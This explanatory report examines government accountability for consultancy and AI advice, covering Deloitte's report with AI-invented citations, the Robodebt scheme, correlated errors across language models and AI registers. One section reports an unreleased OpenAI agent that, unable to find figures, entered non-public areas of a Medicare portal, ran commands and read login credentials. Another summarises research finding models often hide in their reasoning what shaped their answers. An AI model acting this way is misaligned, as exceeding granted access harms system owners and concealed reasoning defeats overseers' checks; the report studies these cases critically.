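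After assessing a proposal from Deloitte, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations let the team analyse the system's computer code with a ChatGPT-based tool on the department's own Microsoft cloud account. It had not agreed to AI preparing citations. When Rishniw asked for money back, she argued in a letter, which the department released, that the final payment depended on a report of professional quality and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She did not cite a contract clause that forbade using AI to prepare citations.

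The revised report, published on 3 October, disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, which the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives identifies as GPT-4o. In its covering letter, Deloitte described this disclosure as a record of the code-analysis tool, which the department had approved. The letter lists no similar disclosure about the AI that caused the false references.

### What Deloitte told its client

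Deloitte answered within hours when asked what had gone wrong, but its first answers were wrong or incomplete. Being able to ask such questions is one supposed advantage of a human counterpart. On the afternoon of 22 August, Deloitte sent the department a draft press statement saying that "a few titles" did not match their sources. That evening, it wrote that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list. None of its replies that day mentioned AI. Five days later, the newspaper asked about the invented quotation, which was in the body of the report.

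On 2 September, Deloitte told the finance department that AI had caused the errors and said it had informed the employment department of the cause. Rishniw replied that Deloitte had "at no point" done so. Deloitte later accepted that it had not initially told her department about the AI.

Deloitte also changed its account of how staff had checked the AI's output. In September, it said that they had reviewed the output in line with their training and the firm's policies, but had missed some errors. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), dated 14 October, the chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

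If officials had written the prompts themselves, they would at least have known that AI had prepared the citations. A consultancy can hide this from its client, and this risk will grow as firms use AI more. According to Paoli, Anthropic announced a partnership in October 2025 that would make Claude available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had a similar experience. It paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page health report and released it in May 2025. That November, The Independent, a local news outlet, found what appeared to be AI-generated errors in the report, according to Fortune (2025). The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that Deloitte either didn't understand the technology or didn't care to check its output. Deloitte's letter to the Australian finance department suggests that staff may instead have known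 AI could invent sources but checked its work badly.

### Whether the recommendations stood

Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department accepted this. Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces an Australian Financial Review article.

The replacement references give some support to both sides. The original report cited Crawford's non-existent book in six footnotes, each with page numbers. Deloitte replaced all six citations with one real chapter that she co-wrote, and gave no page numbers. It also replaced a non-existent article about social security with a real one about the office of Australia's information commissioner. If Deloitte could replace the sources without changing the argument, the argument probably hadn't come from them. The findings may therefore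 be sound, but the footnotes misled readers about how much research supported them.

The report's main finding had support beyond its footnotes. Deloitte had examined the system's code, interviewed people and read internal documents. According to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), Deloitte could not give an assurance that the system operated lawfully. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, had already published a critical report on payment penalties. The department would therefore have had good reason to repair the system even without the footnotes.

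The recommendations on legal principles and system design deserve more caution. One recommended an overall strategy to develop and manage the system, and cited an article by the welfare lawyer Terry Carney under the wrong title. According to the newspaper's enquiry, the real article argued against excessively restrictive conditions on benefits. Deloitte replied that its proposal for flexible software would help tailor decisions to individuals, and called the conflict "largely academic". This reply may be a reasonable defence of the proposal, but it doesn't show that Carney's article supports it.

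Deloitte said that the September version followed a comprehensive independent review under its chief risk officer. That version also needed correcting, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

### What redress the department had

The first form of redress was against individuals. By December 2025, the Deloitte partner responsible for the report was "retiring" from the firm, according to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review article. Natalie James, the head of the employment department, told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff, but she didn't know how many. Nobody had named the partner publicly, so outsiders could not judge whether the right person had been held responsible.

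The department used its contract with Deloitte to get a refund of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. It still paid about A$342,000 for a report it had to publish three times. Senator Barbara Pocock of the Greens called for a full refund. In December, officials said they could still seek more money if the finance department found that Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers.

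The department's legal position may not have been very strong. Deloitte's letters carry a notice that a professional standards scheme limits its liability. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), delivered two weeks before the final report, says at the start that the work was advisory, did not follow Australia's auditing and assurance standards, and came with no warranty of completeness. But Deloitte had a commercial reason to repay the money. It had won contracts worth almost A$25 million from this department alone since 2021, so a refund of less than A$100,000 was a cheap way to help protect the relationship.

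The finance department wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the previous year to ask about the quality of the firm's work. It was also reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

Such attention can lose a consultancy government work. After a scandal over confidential government tax plans, the Department of Finance examined the ethics of another consultancy, PwC Australia, and finished in August 2025. According to a later department briefing, PwC had not won a competitive tender since then, even though the government had told agencies to treat it like any other supplier.

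Reputation can deter bad work only if buyers hear about it. Since May 2023, the government has required suppliers to report "significant events", but Deloitte argued that the faulty report didn't have serious enough consequences to count as one. The finance department learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. The government also reports breaches of the supplier code to the Senate, but only for consultancy contracts of A$2 million or more, so this contract would have been too small to appear.

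The last form of redress was political. Senators asked about the report in October and December 2025. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) summary for 9 October lists the decision to hire Deloitte and the use of AI among the topics. The people who answered were mainly officials. James had to explain what her department had bought, but she could also say that Deloitte had let it down.

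### If officials had used the model themselves

If officials had put the same citations into GPT-4o and published the output, there would have been no partner to retire, but one official would have written the prompt and another would have approved the report. The department could have disciplined them, and senators could have questioned its head, who would have found it harder to blame someone else. That might have made officials check more carefully.

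The contract would offer much less. OpenAI's standard business terms of November 2023 provide the service "as is" and make the customer responsible for checking the output's accuracy. With exceptions such as gross negligence, they limit each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI may have changed these terms since, and a government may be able to negotiate its own. A department that uses the model through Microsoft's cloud, as this one did for the code analysis, would have to rely on its agreement with Microsoft instead.

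A department seeking damages from an AI supplier would first have to show that the supplier had broken a promise, which might be a bigger obstacle than the limit on damages. If the department paid A$1 million a year for licences, the limit would be about ten times what Deloitte repaid. Deloitte promised a report of professional quality, and false references broke that promise. An AI supplier that provides access to a model and tells the customer to check the answers has made no such promise about the report.

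An AI report would also leave less to refund, because most of its cost is officials' time. A department that spent A$50,000 of staff time on a bad report and recovered nothing would still lose far less than the A$342,000 this department paid after its refund. Losing the right to a refund is therefore a weak reason not to use AI for the report. It would be a much stronger reason if bad advice led to large losses later, but the professional standards scheme and the disclaimers might make those losses hard to recover from Deloitte too.

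Reputation would probably put less pressure on an AI supplier than on Deloitte. Deloitte's mistake was embarrassing because clients pay it to get such things right. People already know that AI models invent references, so buyers would learn little about OpenAI from another example. An AI supplier with customers all over the world also has less to fear from losing one department, although a whole government might have more influence.

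In both Australia and Canada, people outside government found the errors in a published report. A department might never publish a report that its own officials had made with AI for internal use. The Senate ordered the release of Deloitte's report before it was published, according to InnovationAus' *Senate demands release of welfare tech probe*, but senators can demand a document only if they know it exists. Losing outside scrutiny may be more serious than losing the refund, because someone has to discover a mistake before anyone can seek redress for it.

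When a department uses AI to write a report, it remains responsible for what it publishes, but it no longer has an outside party that has promised a sound report and will lose money or future work if the report is bad. A government could buy part of that promise separately, for example by paying a firm to check every reference and refund its fee for any false one it misses. That would cost far less than commissioning the whole report, but it wouldn't protect the department from bad advice with sound references.

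### When parliament called OpenAI

An AI system's supplier can appear before a parliament in the system's place. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee after one of the company's AI agents had entered a private part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as opening websites and running commands, to complete a task.

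Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that OpenAI had asked an unreleased model it was testing to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it entered non-public areas of the portal without permission, ran commands, read internal files and login credentials, and saved files there. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen any patient records.

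This happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said that staff had wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the government might never have discovered the breach without the email. Like Deloitte, OpenAI was slow to share information that the government needed.

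The hearing produced some redress. OpenAI apologised, answered questions in public and promised to report future breaches at once. It told the committee that it now monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But the committee could not question OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to appear. An Australian committee has little practical power to compel someone who lives abroad.

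The Medicare breach differs from bought advice because OpenAI itself was using the system. It chose the task, ran the model and was responsible for keeping it under control. The Australian government had not asked for the work, so it had no contract to enforce and no fee to recover, but it could consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. If an official asks a model for a report and publishes its false references, the official has chosen the task and decided to trust the answer. A committee could still summon the supplier, but the supplier could reply that it had told the department in its terms to check the answer.

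Australia is considering a law that would require AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome one. Such a law could have shortened the delay over Medicare. It would not require anyone to report a false footnote, so the department would still depend on its own checks and on readers like Rudge to catch bad advice.

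## Robodebt, an automated decision made at scale

The court case that Deloitte's report misquoted was about Robodebt, a scheme that Australia's government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Robodebt used a fixed rule and no machine learning, so it was much simpler than today's AI systems, but it is useful here because it is unusually well documented. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses before it reported in July 2023.

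### How averaging created debts

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, because the benefit for each fortnight depended on what they earned in it. Tax records showed only what an employer had paid them over a longer period, usually a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two. Its software divided a person's annual pay equally among the fortnights of the year and looked for fortnights in which this average was higher than the reported earnings. The department then invited the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they failed to.

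Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her annual pay is A$13,000, so averaging assigns A$500 to every fortnight, including those when she had no work. Assume for illustration that people on benefit can earn A$150 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each additional dollar. Earnings of A$500 would then reduce her benefit by A$175 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the department would claim A$2,275 from her, although she owed nothing.

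A debt of A$2,275 would be correct for a man who earned A$500 every fortnight but reported no earnings during the 13 fortnights he spent on benefit. His annual pay is also A$13,000, so no software could distinguish him from the woman using that figure alone. A current AI system might have written her a more convincing letter, but the debt would still have been false. Somebody had to see payslips or ask the employer to find out what each person earned while on benefit.

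In practice, the department often averaged over the period of employment the employer had reported, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. If the employer had recorded the woman's 26 weeks accurately, she would have been safe. But the recorded dates were sometimes wrong, and correct dates don't help a casual worker whose hours vary from one fortnight to the next. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, writes in Austaxpolicy that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year because the tax and academic years don't coincide.

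### From thousands of reviews to hundreds of thousands

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their real income. A compliance officer read the file and could ask the employer for details. The department reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each financial year this way. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken more than 40 years at the old pace. The expected savings of about A$1 billion depended on keeping staff out of most cases.

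A department that can review only 20,000 files has to choose the most suspicious ones. The Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the overpayments. The remaining discrepancies were therefore less likely to be real debts, and the department put them through a process with fewer checks. AI could lead to the same mistake, because officials have little reason to leave out the cases a method handles badly when each extra case costs almost nothing.

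The department's pilot implied that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Officials expanded the scheme anyway. In January 2017, a worker at Centrelink, the department's benefits service, told a journalist that staff could not check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. These workers distrusted the software and still had the skill to spot false debts, but managers had taken away their authority to act on them. Automation bias therefore doesn't explain the failure to check.

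The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, according to the Royal Commission. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, puts the debts raised at A$1.73 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The Royal Commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

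The government settled a class action for A$112 million, including legal costs, in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Claimants later reopened the case using evidence from the Royal Commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

### The report that PwC finished but did not deliver

The consultancy PwC had a chance to warn the government. In January 2017, as newspapers reported many complaints about false debts, the head of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, phoned a PwC partner to ask about an outside review. The department agreed to pay A$853,859, excluding tax, and the contract required PwC to deliver a final report, among other things. PwC had a 106-page draft by the end of May but never delivered the report. The department still paid the second half of the fee in June.

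The National Anti-Corruption Commission confirmed this part of the Royal Commission's account but disagreed about who had stopped the report. The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had stopped it to protect the department's reputation and her own. After hearing more evidence, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that her deputy, Malisa Golightly, had probably done so without Campbell's involvement. Neither the department nor PwC has a written record of the decision, so both conclusions are inferences.

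Both inquiries agreed the motive was reputation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought officials feared someone would leak the report or obtain it under freedom of information law. They worried less about PwC's slides, which were attached to a Cabinet submission and so were likely to stay secret.

The report might not have stopped Robodebt even if PwC had delivered it. *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, a minister's answer to parliament published by the Department of Social Services, says that the draft put the error rate at 27% or more and that the government missed an opportunity to end the scheme. But PwC's contract did not ask it to examine whether averaging produced accurate debts. The draft called the scheme's intent sound and recommended redesigning how the department carried it out. Campbell and the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, saw PwC's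 slides in May 2017, and averaging continued for another two and a half years. The Royal Commission considered the draft much more critical than the slides, but an official who had read both said they contained the same criticisms.

PwC's emails also show a client shaping a consultancy's advice. At 10:30 one night in April, Golightly asked a PwC partner to say on the slides, if PwC believed it, that dealing with people online was still the right approach, because the media had questioned it. The partner agreed 13 minutes later. Another partner then wrote that he wanted to discuss how far PwC was "selling the message" of Golightly instead of presenting its own analysis. An AI system would probably have added the sentence at once, but it would not have raised that doubt with a colleague, and its agreement would have reassured a minister less.

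PwC promised in 2023 to repay its whole fee, according to Crikey (2023), whereas Deloitte repaid only part of its fee for the faulty report. Neither repayment settled what the ministers and officials who ran Robodebt should answer for.

### Who answered for the scheme

The fault in Robodebt was in its averaging rule, which anyone could write in a few lines and a lawyer could compare with the legislation. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Yet the proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that the government would not change how it assessed income.

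In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and concluded that it complied with the law. The Royal Commission found that two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office. Averaging ended only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of it were unlawful. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in June 2020, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024). Morrison had taken the proposal to Cabinet as a minister in 2015.

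The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question. His officials had first told him the scheme would need new legislation, but the final proposal said it would not. The commission referred parts of its report to four bodies, including the federal police, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023).

The referrals took years to produce results. The Australian Public Service Commission ran its own inquiries and announced in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had received six names, at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reproduces the commission's explanation that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. The anti-corruption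 commission's inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a new investigation began in April 2025.

In March 2026, that investigation found that two of the six had engaged in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to the Commission would have been inadmissible in a criminal court. The Commission took evidence from 39 witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticised this as a failure to expose the conduct to the public.

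The other four, including Morrison and Campbell, were cleared of corruption. The law defines corrupt conduct partly by its effect on the honesty or impartiality of an official's work, so doing the work badly is not enough. A minister can therefore be responsible for an unlawful automated scheme without being corrupt, and the main penalty may then be political.

The corruption findings depended on what people knew, and much of the evidence came from old legal advice and emails. Dishonesty could be harder to prove if officials had relied on an AI system's incorrect advice that a scheme was lawful, because they could say they believed it. Governments that want to hold someone accountable for such a mistake would need to make a named official responsible for checking the system before using it, regardless of what that official later claims to have believed.

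The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that the government consider creating a body to audit them. Publication could have exposed Robodebt quickly, because a welfare lawyer could have seen the problem with averaging. Publishing an AI system's algorithm would reveal much less, because its mistakes usually appear only when someone tests it on real cases. The audit recommendation is therefore more important for AI.

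Australia still had no binding legal framework for automated decisions in November 2026, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report. The report describes a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, about a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the staff who assess them are not allowed to correct its results. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and allow a review.

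### What scale changes

A government can make as many mistakes with many advisers as with one, but the mistakes are distributed differently. Suppose 100 offices each use an independent adviser with a 5% chance of being wrong. On average, five offices make a mistake. About 98% of the time, between one and ten offices do, and there is practically no chance that all 100 will be wrong.

Now suppose all 100 offices rely on one source, which has a 5% chance of a fault that affects them all. The expected number of mistakes is still five. But 95% of the time no office makes a mistake, and the other 5% of the time all 100 do.

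A shared source of advice is more dangerous than independent advisers if the harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. An appeals body that can handle complaints about ten offices will cope in almost every year if the offices have independent advisers, but it can't cope when a shared source leads 100 offices to make the same mistake at once. People may also take longer to find that mistake, because the offices all reject the same claims. With independent advisers, an office that rejected an unusual number of claims would stand out from its neighbours.

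AI advice will rarely be this uniform. The 100 offices would ask different questions, and a fault in how a system interprets housing law would not affect an office that uses it to plan bus routes. Robodebt came close to the extreme case because the department applied the same rule to everyone.

### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Buying from several AI suppliers would help only if their models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models, the kind of AI behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers.

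A second set, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers, gave a similar result. Pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they were from different companies. A government that buys the two best models may therefore get less independent advice than it expects.

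These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Exam writers choose tempting wrong answers, so human candidates would also agree more often than chance. The study does not compare the models with people on these questions. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case two models that both answered correctly would count as making the same mistake. That would affect accurate models most. However, Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, which found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

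Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to choose whom to interview. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so these rejections may not all have been mistakes. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's model may also be rejected by the others, and a benefit claimant can't apply to another government.

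The overlap also makes it harder to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade the answers of less accurate models, the graders gave grades that were too high, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. A department that wants an independent check would do better to compare a sample of decisions with payslips, court rulings or other evidence that doesn't come from a language model.

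### Whether a shared error is easier to correct

Consultancies can cause correlated errors too. A firm that sells much the same template to 30 clients can repeat one mistake 30 times. The advice on outsourcing that English hospitals bought, for example, was fairly standard. Contractors' software can have the same effect without any AI. Officials found the same eligibility fault in the Medicaid systems of 29 American states. AI may still increase the risk, because even a large consultancy needs staff for each project, and they may notice that the template doesn't fit. An AI system can serve another office without anyone from the supplier looking at that office's circumstances.

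A shared source also makes errors easier to correct, because someone who finds the fault can fix it everywhere at once. In 2020, the Australian government zeroed every debt that was based on averaging. If thousands of officials had each misjudged cases in their own way, someone would have had to reopen the files one by one.

That correction was possible because the rule was fixed and the department could identify the debts it had produced. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and a supplier may replace it with a new version. To trace a fault, a department would have to record which version it used in each case and what instructions and material the model received. With those records, it could find every affected decision and run the cases again.

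But even a government that can correct an error quickly may not want to. A caseworker who admits a mistake might have to refund one person, whereas the Australian government had to give up more than A$1.7 billion in claimed debts. The more people an error affects, the harder it is for officials to admit it. Admitting the Robodebt error would have been least expensive after the pilot, before most of the demands had gone out. But the government had already counted the savings in its budget, so stopping would have meant finding the money elsewhere.

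## Public records of what governments buy and whether it can be checked

An audit body like the one the Royal Commission on Robodebt suggested would first have to find out which systems departments use. Governments have had decades to keep similar records of their use of consultancies, and Britain has kept them poorly.

### What Britain spends on consultancies

The Treasury estimates that central government spent about £1.36 billion on consultants in 2022–23, but other sources put the figure as high as £2.23 billion, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Chancellor’s pledge to cut billions in govt’s consultancy spending in doubt* (March 2026). The committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, concluded that the government lacks accurate data on this spending and so can't set a meaningful target for cutting it.

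The committee drew on the National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025), which compares four sources that officials use.

| Source | 2017–18 (£bn) | 2022–23 (£bn) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments' annual reports | 0.94 | 1.34 | +43% |
| Departments' returns to the Treasury | 1.33 | 1.36 | +2% |
| Oxygen Finance, a private database of published invoices | 1.49 | 1.68 | +13% |
| Jaggaer, software that draws on government purchasing data | 1.40 | 2.23 | +59% |

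Depending on the source, spending barely changed over five years or rose by more than half.

Officials told the Public Accounts Committee that they trust the lowest figure for consultancy spending. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Catherine Little, the head of the Cabinet Office, argued that outside databases overstate the total because they count other services as consultancy, such as the teaching included in the contract for training civil servants. This is a fair objection to a database that classifies everything a consultancy sells as consultancy, but the highest figure comes from software that uses the government's own purchasing data. A Treasury official also called the annual reports the audited measure of spending, although the National Audit Office says the consultancy figure in them is unaudited.

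The Cabinet Office counts only time-limited advice outside a department's routine work as consultancy. "Professional services" are mostly not advice, and "contingent labour" means temporary staff. A contract with one firm to design, manage and deliver a new digital service can include all three, so someone has to divide the cost among the categories.

Suppose a department pays a firm £10 million a year, of which it records £4 million as consultancy. The next year it describes half of that advice as project management and records it under professional services. Its recorded consultancy spending falls to £2 million, but the firm still receives £10 million. This can happen without anyone lying, because advising on a project and managing it overlap.

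This matters because ministers have promised to halve consultancy spending. *MPs express doubts over plan to halve consultancy spend* (Markson, 2026) quotes the committee's warning that departments could "reclassify spending and under-report rather than reduce spending". The committee did not show that any department had done so deliberately. The Ministry of Defence's reported consultancy spending fell to £292 million in 2022–23, its lowest in six years, and the National Audit Office presents this as good practice. But the ministry also changed how it categorised consultancy during those years, so how much of the fall was real is unclear.

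The government says it has already cut consultancy spending by more than £550 million. Trendall (2026), in *Consultancy spend*, reports that the government set this target after finding that departments planned to spend just over £1.5 billion between July 2024 and March 2025. If the saving is measured against those plans, departments still spent about £950 million in nine months, or about £1.27 billion a year. That is only 5% less than the £1.34 billion in the annual reports for 2022–23.

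In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government accepted the committee's recommendations. The Cabinet Office asked each department to identify its ten largest suppliers of consultancy, professional services and contingent labour, and report what it pays each one in all three categories. This should make relabelling easier to spot, because moving a payment between categories doesn't change the supplier's total. UK Parliament's *Government's use of external consultants* (2025) lists the resulting table of suppliers, which the Cabinet Office sent to the committee in July 2026.

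The National Audit Office found that the government collects data on what it spends on consultants but not on how it uses them, so an auditor with an accurate total still couldn't tell what the consultants did. Nor can departments easily see which skills they keep hiring consultants to provide, which would be the best evidence of dependence. If a department replaced some of its consultants with an AI subscription, it would probably record the cost as software, and the consultancy figures would show only a saving.

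### What AI suppliers disclose

Some American governments ask AI suppliers to describe their systems before a sale. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, has a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions, including what a system is for, what data its developers trained it on and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies use the fact sheet.

For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed ten officials and nine people from suppliers. Two researchers separately scored each fact sheet on four topics, using a published scale of one to three, and settled disagreements by discussion.

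Suppliers did best at explaining what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 fact sheets receiving full marks. Twenty-two received the lowest mark on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one fact sheets gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy.

The numbers suppliers did give were hard to interpret. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none had tested its system on a public dataset. Suppose a system is meant to flag incomplete applications for building permits, and 90% of applications are complete. A system that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate, even though it missed every incomplete application.

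Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they feared competitors would read what they wrote in the fact sheets, because public-records laws can force a government to release them. Many suppliers also build their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and don't know what data went into it. The coalition publishes completed fact sheets in a searchable registry, so suppliers treat them as advertising. Some officials were happy with that, and one said that how the AI worked didn't matter, only how it solved the problem.

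The scores measure how much suppliers disclosed, not how good their systems are, so a supplier with excellent test results could have scored low by keeping them secret. The sample may also make suppliers in general look more open than they are, because it includes only those willing to complete a fact sheet.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the fact sheets to start a conversation, not to certify a system. One official said a supplier had answered as well as it could because it knew the agency wasn't trying to catch it out. Suppliers may well tell officials more in private, but then outsiders can't check the answers, and it was an outside reader who found the errors in Deloitte's report for the Australian government.

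### What Canada's register lists

The first version of Canada's federal AI register, released in November 2025, covers 409 systems in 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* counted the entries by characteristics such as developer and intended user, and coded their written descriptions for information about the algorithm, the procedures around it and the judgement left to staff. One researcher did the initial coding and refined it with three colleagues, so another team might have classified some entries differently.

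Departments built 43.3% of the systems in-house and got 38.1% from outside suppliers. Microsoft supplied 46 systems, about 30% of the outside total. The in-house share may overstate the government's independence, because a department can build its own chatbot on a model it rents from an AI supplier. The percentages also give a small pilot the same weight as a system that every border officer uses, and 44% of the systems were still in development.

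The register's entries describe what a system can do and how much work it should save. They rarely explain how staff learn to use it, and many mention no limitations. For example, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. But the register has almost no information on how officers review the tool's flags, so a traveller can't tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or whether it automatically leads to a search.

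The register also does not list Chinook, at least not under that name, although the immigration department has used the tool to process visa and study permit applications.

*Bureaucratic Silences* attributes these gaps to the register's design and to departments' freedom to interpret central rules. The government presented the register partly as a way to avoid duplication and help departments work more efficiently. A department looking for a translation tool to copy needs to know who has one, but it doesn't need to know when staff may overrule the tool. Security may also justify some vagueness about border and cybersecurity systems.

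Canada has a separate assessment for the risks of automated decisions, but a study cited in *Bureaucratic Silences* found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Some of the rest may not have needed one. The researchers read only the register, so some departments may train their staff well without mentioning it there.

The register has gaps, but it gives the public a list of systems and their purposes, while Britain's totals for consultancy spending include no comparable list.

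### Use, reasons and accuracy

An auditor may want to know whether officials used an adviser, why it gave a particular answer, and how often its answers are right. The first two can be harder to find out for an AI system than for a consultancy, but the third can be much easier.

Hiring a consultancy produces a contract and invoices, even if the department misclassifies them, but when an official pastes a case into an AI system, the decision may show no sign of it. Canada's register lists the systems that departments have, but not which cases officials used them for.

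Logging can reverse this disadvantage. A department can make its AI system save every question, document and answer, whereas no consultancy records everything its team says while writing a report. But a log won't capture what an official does on a private account, or what a consultancy does with AI on its own computers. The government promised in HM Treasury's minutes that new guidance would cover consultancies' use of AI.

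An auditor who wants to know why a consultancy gave its advice can question the consultants and read their emails, as the Robodebt inquiries did with PwC. People may misremember their reasons or make them sound better afterwards, but emails written at the time are harder to change.

An AI system will also explain its answer if asked, but the explanation may leave out what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but an auditor can't assume that they do.

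The researchers could tell that the hint mattered because they had also asked the question without it. An auditor can use the same method, and it works even if the model's explanation is misleading.

A consultancy's accuracy is hard to measure because it does too few comparable projects. If one of a firm's ten reports proved badly wrong, its true failure rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 45%. A government can test an AI system on 1,000 old cases where the right decision is known. If the system gets 60 wrong, its error rate on cases like these is probably between 4.5% and 7.5%.

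### Changing one fact

An auditor can give a model the same case a thousand times and change a single fact. Running two versions of many different cases is usually more informative, because it shows whether the fact matters in general.

Suppose a council uses an AI system to decide which hardship grant applications need a fraud check. Under the rules, an applicant's type of housing should make no difference. An auditor takes 1,000 past applications from people in rented flats and copies each one, changing the housing to a hostel. She then runs both versions through the system, with these invented results.

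| | Hostel version referred | Hostel version not referred |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat version referred** | 90 | 10 |
| **Flat version not referred** | 32 | 868 |

The system refers 100 applicants for a fraud check when they live in flats and 122 when the same people live in hostels. Its decision changes for 42 applicants: it refers 32 only when they live in hostels and 10 only when they live in flats. If housing had no effect, changes in each direction would be about equally common, and a split at least as uneven as 32 to 10 would occur in only about one in 1,000 such tests.

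Some of the 42 changes may be unrelated to housing, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. To check, the auditor runs the flat versions again. Suppose 20 answers change, ten in each direction. Random variation would then explain about 20 of the 42 changes, leaving roughly 22 extra referrals per 1,000 applicants that are probably due to the word "hostel".

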